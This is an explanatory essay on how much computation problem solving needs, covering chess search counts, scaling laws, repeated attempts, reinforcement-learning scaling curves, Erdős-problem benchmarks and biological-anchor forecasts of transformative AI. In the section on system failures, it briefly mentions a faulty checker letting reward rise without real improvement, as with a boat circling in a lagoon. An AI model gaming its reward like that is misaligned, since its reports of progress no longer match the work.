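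The same paper classifies other well-known arguments against language models, many of which turn out to be claims about learnability. For instance, Yann LeCun holds that language models lack a model of the world. On Guerzhoy's reading, a large enough network could represent such a model, so the claim is that language models can't learn one from text alone. Experiments can test such claims, but none of them has a proof.

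### What would a valid proof need?

The theorems establish that no method works on every problem. Search and learning succeed only where a problem has structure they can use. A proof that a particular useful problem is out of reach would also have to describe the cases that occur in practice and the standard a solution must meet.

Chess shows how much depends on the standard a machine has to meet. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that the time needed to play perfectly on an n-by-n board grows exponentially with n. Their theorem didn't rule out Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, because a real board has a fixed size and beating Kasparov, who made mistakes, didn't require perfect play.

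Cryptographers can sometimes meet both requirements. To use a *one-time pad*, a sender takes a secret list of random bits, as long as the message, and flips the message's bits wherever the list has a 1. For anyone without the list, the coded text is equally compatible with every message of that length, so even unlimited computation can't reveal which one the sender wrote. The equal average behind the no-free-lunch theorems is realistic here because the sender created it on purpose. Nobody has given a comparable description of the cases that arise in medicine, mathematical research or human behaviour in general.

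## How can one tell whether there is enough computation for a given task?

If no theorem rules out solving a task by computation, one has to estimate how much computation it would take. This is easiest for a task like chess, where one can count the possibilities.

### Counting the search tree

Deep Blue would have needed about 160 years to examine every line of play six moves ahead for each side, based on Shannon's estimate of the number of legal moves per position. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, slightly more than Shannon assumed. Looking ahead 12 half-moves therefore means examining 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions, which would take about 540 years.

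Deep Blue skipped most of this work by using a method called *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose the program has examined White's move A and found that Black's best reply leads to a score of +1. It then examines move B, and the first reply it tries leads to −7. Black can hold White to −7 or less after B, so B is worse than A, and the program can skip the other 34 replies.

The saving is greatest if the program always tries the best move first. To prove that a score is right, it must show that White can get at least that much whatever Black does. This takes one move for White at each turn and every reply for Black, so there are 35 options at only six of the 12 half-moves. It must also show that Black can hold White to that score, which takes another 35⁶ positions. One line of play belongs to both proofs, so the total is:

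35⁶ + 35⁶ − 1 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁹ positions, or 18 seconds

A common shortcut is to take the square root of the full count, which gives about 2 × 10⁹ positions and a search time of nine seconds. If the moves come in random order, the count is closer to 35⁹, and the search takes four and a half days. Trying good moves first speeds up the search as much as using a computer about 20,000 times as fast. This is one reason built-in chess knowledge helped Deep Blue and a learned policy so greatly reduces the computation needed for search.

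A count of this kind shows how much computation it takes to search to a certain depth, but not how deep a program must search to win. Engineers had to find the necessary depth by playing matches. A huge count also doesn't prove that a task needs too much computation, since the colouring problem had one and was solved in two days.

### Extrapolating from small runs

Nobody can usefully count the possible translations of a novel. For systems that learn, engineers instead train several small versions and fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error or score to its computation, size or data. The usual form for a model that learns to predict text is:

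error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict every next word. The rest of the error is the *reducible error*. Engineers find A and the exponent α by fitting the formula to their small runs. Suppose the reducible error is 1.00 after 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.70 after 10²¹. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible error by 0.70, so the formula predicts a reducible error of 0.70⁴, or 0.24, for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

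Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times as much computation, so the price depends heavily on the exponent:

| α | Reduction from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 1,000,000 times as much |
| 0.15 | 29% | 100 times as much |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much |

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models, using a formula without E. They recommended spending most of any larger budget on a bigger model. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. Their model Chinchilla did better than DeepMind's earlier Gopher with about the same computation, using a quarter as many parameters and more than four times as much text.

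Hoffmann's formula implies an exponent of about 0.15, which means each halving takes roughly 90 times the computation. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, refitted the same data and got an exponent of about 0.18, which lowers the estimate to around 50 times. A small correction to the fit nearly halved the estimate. Kaplan's advice shows a second danger, which is that a law fitted to runs with a poor training method doesn't predict what a better method could do.

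People can also extrapolate from small problems to large ones. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Until play was nearly perfect, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. Each additional row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and the results on small boards accurately predicted those on larger ones.

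Perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the pattern continued, a 13 × 13 board would take about 2,400 (7⁴) times as long, or 300 days on one card and one day on 300 cards. A 19 × 19 board would take nearly 100,000 years on one card. Jones stopped at 9 × 9 because the program he used as a standard of perfect play could not handle larger boards, so the figures for larger boards are extrapolations. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar relationship between computation and strength in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

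### From predicted error to success on tasks

A language model's error is an average over all the words in a text, while success on a task may depend on a few of them. Many tasks also require many steps in sequence. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. A smooth fall in the error per step can thus take a model from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. If small models never succeed, engineers can learn little from them about when a larger one will, unless they know how many steps the task has and whether the model can repair its mistakes.

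The law itself may also change. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) uses a formula that allows the slope to change, and it accurately extrapolated Jones's measurements of how Hex players improve with more search. But no formula can reliably predict a change that is undetectable in the small runs.

### Repeated attempts

A more direct method is to let the system try the task many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

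chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 150 attempts give a 95% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts. If each attempt costs $300 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a buyer should budget for 3,000 attempts, or $900,000.

Making 3,000 attempts works only with a checker that can find the correct answer among them. Without one, people can take the most common answer, but that may be wrong. If 2% of attempts give the right answer and 10% make the same mistake, more attempts only make it more certain that the mistake will be the most common answer. If the chance that an attempt succeeds is zero, no number of attempts will help.

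An average success rate can hide many tasks that a model never completes. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, reports a rule of thumb that METR uses for tasks on which a model's average success rate is 50%. The model always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. If the model had a 50% chance of completing each task on every attempt, ten attempts per task would solve 99.9% of them. Under METR's rule, ten attempts solve only about two-thirds, and further attempts add almost nothing.

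*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. On a set of reasoning problems called BoxNet, a language model with 14 billion parameters got 3.8% right on the first attempt. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, 1,024 attempts at each would have solved practically all of them, but they solved only 34%. When the number of attempts, n, is large, the share of problems solved depends mostly on those with about a 1/n chance of success per attempt, and the average success rate is a poor guide to them.

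Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems raised the two BoxNet figures to 9.9% and 51%. On most of the mathematics tests, however, it improved first attempts but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. So the researchers at Tsinghua and Nvidia, who disagreed about whether such training adds new abilities, may both have been right about their own experiments. Training makes some approaches more likely and others less likely, so its effect on a problem depends on which approach the problem needs. Across 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues found that the trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers took an approach that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question.

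### Trading training for search

Builders can also choose whether to use computation for training or each time the system runs. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training allowed a player to reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. He had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same improvement. He explains the result by noting that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

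Which is cheaper overall depends on how often people will use the system. Let T be the cost of training and I the cost of each use. Ten times the training adds 9T and saves 14/15 of I each time, so it pays for itself after:

9T ÷ (14/15 × I) ≈ 9.6 × T/I uses

If a model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, a company that expects to need more than about 10 billion answers should train it longer. A mathematician who wants one proof should spend the money on search instead.

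The ratio of 10 to 15 comes from one small board game, and nobody should assume that it holds for language models.

### How far does reinforcement learning scale?

The score on a test can't exceed 100%, so researchers often describe reinforcement learning with a curve that levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one:

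score = R + (A − R) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

R is the score before this training and A is the ceiling. M is the computation needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R is 20%, A is 60%, M is 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) and B is 1. The score is 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000, and it never passes 60%.

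Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems and tested it on 1,000 held-back problems from the same collection. A curve fitted to the scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depends on the training setup. In one comparison, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A system that has levelled off may therefore still improve at the same task with a different method or a larger model. Khatri and colleagues also found that a method can look better in a short run but do worse in a long one, much as Sutton would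 expect.

Short training runs may not show where performance will level off. Cheng and colleagues fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs. One curve levels off, and the other rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in computation. The two curves were often nearly identical over that range. When training continued to 350 steps, almost twice the computation, one run stayed closer to the steady rise while the other began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning.

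Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a preprint from November 2025, that reinforcement learning is becoming too expensive. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. On a mathematics competition, 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training compute.

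Ord then estimated how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much training on text. He assumed that this is worth 1,000 times the inference compute, and so about 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning. He cites Jones as one source for the inference figure, but Jones's ratio gives 15 × 15 = 225, which squares to about 50,000 instead of a million. The estimate is therefore uncertain, though even the lower figure would be very expensive.

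The early gains added little to the total computation used for training because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computation as training on text, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord's argument about this change is sound, since it is only arithmetic, but his exchange rate is weaker because it rests on a few charts from one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

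The exchange rate also can't hold for every model. If it did, a model with no reinforcement learning could match a heavily trained one by working 100 times as long. But Ord notes that reinforcement learning is what lets models make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example.

Longer reasoning has so far remained affordable. Redwood Research analysed METR's tasks and found that, as they got longer, a successful AI run still cost around 3% as much as paying a person. After this analysis, Wiblin partly withdrew his January 2026 claim that longer reasoning was making AI uneconomical. Someone could therefore spend about 30 times as much on an important task before a person became cheaper, although the extra computation might not help much.

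### A test on open problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), Adamczewski and Bloom tested whether a fixed amount of computation was enough for research mathematics. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August and whose solutions would each deserve a paper in a leading journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours, and Lean checked the proofs.

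GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. At this rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, most of it spent on failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets and different software. The table combines these with the original run:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
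|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), these five solutions took over $220,000 of computation across all attempts, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with $10,000 in the original run. The increase doesn't measure how fast the price rises, because some of the money was spent solving the same problems again and the settings varied. But the pattern resembles METR's rule of thumb. Astra solved two problems every time, three others only some of the time, and the rest never.

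"Never" here means in two to five attempts, which is weak evidence about any single problem. If Astra had a 30% chance per attempt on some problem, it would still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The size of the budget is less of a concern. The failed attempts in the original run spent $545 to $572 each, because Astra's actual prices were about twice as high as the testing software assumed. Some of them may have failed for lack of formal groundwork rather than lack of a proof. An OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in 18 pages, but a Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

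Other AI attempts at Erdős problems had also mostly failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that attempts recorded in a database had a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. Since people rarely publish failures, the announced solutions alone would have suggested a much higher rate.

These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that one AI agent produced almost all of the release's results, each from a single prompt. A better model thus solved at least some of the problems Astra had failed to solve, and did so within weeks, so those failures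 were not evidence that the problems were beyond language models. OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train the better model.

### What is missing when a system fails?

More computation is probably all a task needs if the score keeps rising with each tenfold increase in computation and some attempts already succeed. Another good sign is that the system solves smaller versions of the problem and the computation required grows at a known rate, as in Hex. The system may have too little computation for each decision, which more training won't fix. Ghugare and colleagues proved that on some tasks, a policy with too few computing steps can match the best possible policy on short training tasks and still do arbitrarily worse on infinitely many longer ones. If a system does well on short tasks and fails on long ones, engineers should first try letting it compute for longer before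 each action.

If the curve has levelled off and a change in the training setup raises it again, the problem was the method. A long series of failures also suggests a problem with the method. After 3,000 independent attempts without a success, p is probably below 0.1%, and a buyer would do better to look for a different approach than to pay for 3,000 more. A different approach is also better if the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, as in the pigeon example.

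A model that lacks data typically does well on problems similar to its training examples and poorly on others. An easy test is to add some examples of the missing kind. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 mathematical ones, their model got better at programming.

If there is no checker, some attempts are correct but nobody can tell which. A faulty checker lets the reward keep rising while independent judges see no improvement, as with the boat that circled in a lagoon, and more computation makes this problem worse.

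## Is there enough computation to match human problem solving in general?

Jones could measure how much training it takes to play Hex perfectly because he had a standard of perfect play. Nobody has such a standard for human problem solving as a whole, so researchers have turned to biology. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, how much a person uses while growing up, or how much evolution used before people existed, and compare the result with what AI companies can afford.

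### The brain, a lifetime and evolution

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He started from the retina, which scientists understood well enough to compare with computer vision programs, and scaled the result up to the whole brain. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010, when he thought supercomputers would be this fast. Supercomputers reached that speed by then, but nobody had built human-level AI.

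Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a new estimate of the brain's computation in 2020. One of his methods counts synapses. If a brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on about one signal per second, and each signal is equivalent to about one FLOP, the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All three numbers are uncertain. Some estimates put the number of synapses at only 10¹⁴, and the branches of nerve cells may do additional computation. Carlsmith therefore gave a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

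Hardware this fast is no longer rare. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on low-precision numbers and costs about as much as a new car. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, the hard part is producing the program, which for today's systems means training it.

A human lifetime gives one estimate of the training needed. People take up to about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to mature:

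10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would perform this much computation in 28 hours.

But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution produced. In a draft report, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore also estimated the computation that all animals with nerve cells had performed in the course of evolution. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s:

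10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

In later summaries, Alexander gave this total as 10⁴¹ in 2022 and as 10⁴⁵ in 2026. The calculation in Cotra's report comes to 10⁴¹. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes the calculation in full.

Sempere objects that Cotra counted only what happens in nerve cells. Repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the world in which the animals lived and died, which might take many orders of magnitude more computation. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, calculated upper limits on the total from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, assuming that living things turn energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or a human brain does. These limits were 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure.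 The agreement supports her figure less than it seems to, because the conversion from energy to computation relies on an estimate of what the brain computes, and the limits leave out the computation needed to simulate the world.

### Cotra's forecast

Cotra wanted to know when a company could afford to train *transformative AI*, which she defined as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She gave most weight to an estimate that combines the brain's speed with the way neural networks learn:

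training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in one *subjective second*, the time in which it processes as much as a person does in a second. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain, because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴. According to scaling laws, a model of that size needs K × P^α examples. H is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This can take years for a model that runs a company, but it is almost immediate for a model that predicts words, because each prediction can be checked against the next word.

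If the model needs 10¹⁴ examples and the horizon is one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of 10⁶ seconds, about 12 days, it takes 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra said the horizon length was her greatest source of uncertainty.

She then combined six estimates, which she called biological anchors. The table uses the figures in Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report:

| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
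|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to years | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. Astral Codex Ten swaps the weights for the shortest and longest horizons, giving 20% to the shortest and 15% to the longest. The genome anchor assumes a very long horizon and a model with as many parameters as human DNA has bytes, about 750 million. The median for the lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the simple product of speed and time. Cotra thought the product itself was implausibly low, because DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft had used a comparable amount of computation without having a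 transformative effect.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, more than 100 times the world's annual economic output. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her resulting forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

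### An estimate without the brain

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, proposed a "direct approach" that estimates the computation needed from scaling laws instead of biology. If even an ideal judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of scientists, the model can do that part of a scientist's work. The reducible error in a scaling law equals the average evidence, in bits, that such a judge gets from each word or part of a word.

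Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, has a reducible error of about 0.36 bits per word under Hoffmann's formula. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which takes about 18 words. For the judge to need 1,000 words, the error would have to be 54 times smaller. With an exponent of 0.15, this reduction takes about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, close to Cotra's middle estimates. With the exponent of 0.18 from the later refit, it takes about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 80 times less.

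The method gives only an upper limit, probably a very loose one. An ideal judge notices tiny statistical differences unrelated to the quality of the science, and real readers often cannot recognise a model's writing after several hundred words. Barnett and Besiroglu allowed for weaker judges, but nobody knows how large that correction should be. The calculation also takes a formula fitted to small runs and extrapolates it by more than ten orders of magnitude.

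### What it means that models have passed the lifetime figure

Epoch AI's researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022 and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. Companies rarely publish such figures, but if these estimates are right, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Even with Carlsmith's highest figure for the brain, a lifetime comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total.

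Neither model could do everything that people can, so a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough with the methods used to build them. Evolution's head start explains part of the gap. People also learn from much less data than models do, with much more computation for each piece of it. The brain of someone who takes in 220 million words in 20 years performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, or 3 × 10¹⁵ per word. A model trained on 10 trillion words with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP uses 2 × 10¹² per word, more than 1,000 times less. Most of the brain's computation goes into seeing, moving and other activities, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.

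If someone found a learning method as efficient as a child's, the computers that companies already own would be more than fast enough to run it. The lifetime figure cannot show whether such a method exists without the preparation that evolution gives children, or how long it would take to find.

### Do brains and machines use computation too differently?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected all such estimates in a December 2021 essay. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could get 20 watts. People can see that this comparison is useless because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that brains and chips differ just as much in how they use computation, but people know too little about this to see the difference.

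He applied the same argument to evolution. Engineers can use insights that evolution lacked, so the amount of computation one search needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also thought estimates based on today's methods would usually be too high, because researchers find methods that need less computation as they learn more. He expected human-level AI well before 2050.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra was estimating when one very expensive method would become affordable, not trying to identify the method that would succeed. Somebody might find a cheaper method first, so her figure is better understood as a soft upper limit. He made the same point in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He would take a comparison with the brain's 20 watts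 seriously if, as with computation, AI had improved steadily as it used more power, and machines had begun to see and recognise speech as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's.

Karnofsky's answer justifies measuring progress in FLOP, because more computation does make models better. It does not show that the same number of FLOP achieves the same result in a brain and a machine, which was Yudkowsky's main objection. An upper limit on the computation needed is also useful only if it is reasonably tight. One reader of the exchange accepted that a full simulation of evolution would produce intelligence but thought the number of FLOP required was too large to help predict dates.

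Yudkowsky suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", while Karnofsky thought that something fairly similar, with decades of further innovation, could well become transformative. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-3. Reinforcement learning contributed to this, so Yudkowsky can still say that scaling alone was not enough. But the main design is still in use, which fits Karnofsky's expectation better.

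### Why the forecast now looks too late

Alexander returned to the subject in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. By then, most people in the debate expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He attributes the difference mainly to *effective compute*, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen date. If a company uses four times as much computation as last year and needs only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown eightfold.

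The figures come from John Crox, who checked Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI. The forecasts were for effective compute to grow about 3.6 times per year, but it grew 10.7 times. Physical computation grew 3.6 times per year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient, compared with a forecast efficiency gain of about 1.3 times. Underestimating algorithmic progress therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

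Alexander describes the distance from the models of 2020 to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth by a factor g each year covers that distance in 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years:

| Growth per year | Years to grow by a factor of 10¹² | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

The first date is close to Davidson's median of 2043. Cotra's median was 2052, partly because she expected growth to slow down. Her long-run rates for prices, algorithms and spending combine to growth of only about 2.5 times per year, and at that rate it would take 31 years to reach enough computation.

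Faster growth also makes errors in the anchors matter less. If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher than expected, the date comes more than five years later at the slower rate but less than three years later at the faster one.

The anchors are based on 2020 methods, so we have to convert later training runs before comparing them. If efficiency tripled each year for five years, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be worth about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. That is more than Cotra's median for the human lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of her estimate for the shortest horizon. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 per year, it would reach the shortest-horizon estimate in 2028, the middle horizon in 2030, the longest in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2037.

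METR's measurements don't rule out Cotra's shortest horizon, though Alexander thinks they do because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without having transformed the economy. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long it takes during training to distinguish a good change from a bad one. Cotra also estimated that the shortest horizon would require 10³² FLOP, and nobody has trained a model on that scale. If anything, models trained mostly to predict the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which suggests that training with short horizons is more effective than she feared.

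Alexander's overall verdict is favourable. He argues that Cotra was right about nearly everything except algorithms, and that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox's corrected numbers are used. Critics find this too generous. They argue that averaging several anchors helps only if each is a sensible estimate of the same quantity, and that a figure based on nematodes is not. An absurdly high number and an absurdly low one may cancel out, but that is no reason to trust the numbers in between. They also say that reasoning models, which use much more computation when answering, are the sort of change in method that Yudkowsky had said would upset the forecast. On their figures, GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before it.

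The critics are right about the averaging. The corrected date of 2030 is also weak support for the model, because it agrees only with what people now expect. But Cotra's main assumption, that progress would follow computation fairly smoothly, has held up well so far. She erred in fixing the rate of algorithmic progress at a single value she had hardly studied, and then giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. In 2022, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that using a range of possible rates would make the forecast less confident.

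### How fast do algorithms improve?

The simplest way to measure this rate is to choose an old result and find out how much computation newer methods need to match it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI did this in 2020 for AlexNet. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra based her forecast mainly on this result but assumed a slower rate, because researchers improve faster on a standard test than on a vague goal such as transformative AI.

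Later estimates were higher. In 2024, a team led by Anson Ho at Epoch AI fitted a formula to hundreds of language models and found that the computation required halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3 times per year. *From AGI to ASI* also cites a newer estimate of 6 times per year, made by combining results from many benchmarks on one scale. In December 2025, the researcher Aaron Scher estimated about 60 times per year.

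These numbers differ mainly because they measure different things. Scher measured how much less computation a later model needs to match an earlier model's score. The later model can learn from text that a stronger model wrote, but the computation spent on the stronger model isn't counted. The later model's developers may also have prepared it for the benchmarks used in the comparison. Matching an old result is therefore much easier than producing a new one. If we put 60 times per year into Cotra's calculation, effective compute would have grown by twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025, yet no model in 2025 could do everything that people do.

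Even when nobody copies, how much software appears to have improved depends on the target. Astral Codex Ten quotes Paul Christiano, a researcher who advised Cotra, as saying that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. Modern hardware would have given a larger gain, a factor of well over 1,000. But if the target is the 2015 standard of play, the gain from software looks enormous, because the older programs could not reach that standard on any realistic computer.

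Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models in 2025. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed the main innovations from small models one at a time and found that they accounted for a factor of less than 10. Other innovations, which the team surveyed, accounted for a further factor of less than 10. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so experiments on small models miss most of it.

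Suppose a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. At 10²³ FLOP it is 128 times as efficient. If companies move from the first scale to the second just by buying more chips, a researcher who compares models from different years will record a 64-fold gain in algorithms, although nobody has invented anything new. Forecasts that multiply the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency treat the two as independent. If they are not, algorithmic progress will slow whenever spending does.

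### Chips, power and data

Growth by twelve orders of magnitude at 10.7 times per year includes about a 3-million-fold increase in physical computation. Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, this means a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2032. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electric power and chip supply as the tightest limits.

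A one-gigawatt data centre can run about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed for 100 days, these chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The run in 2032 would therefore take 120 such data centres, or fewer with more efficient chips. The 120 data centres would draw about a quarter of the average electricity consumption of the United States. The run would be extremely expensive but physically possible. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a run of about 10³³ FLOP and hundreds of thousands of these data centres, so the trend has to slow down before then unless chips or algorithms improve much faster.

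Training data may run out sooner. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that companies would use up the public stock of human text, about 300 trillion words and parts of words, between 2026 and 2032. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply thought that suitable data and practice environments were a bigger obstacle than computation. Another answered that companies could buy them. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could spend another 10% to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each to prepare material for five years. This answer is convincing for skills that people can demonstrate or check, but much less so for tasks where even experts find out only years later whether they were right.

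### What such estimates can decide

The biological figures are most useful against the claim that intelligence needs a hopeless amount of computation. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is far smaller than the 10¹²⁰ games in Shannon's estimate for chess, so evolution did not produce people by anything like an exhaustive search. The argument still has a gap, because evolution may have been lucky, and the calculation can only be made on planets where it produced intelligence.

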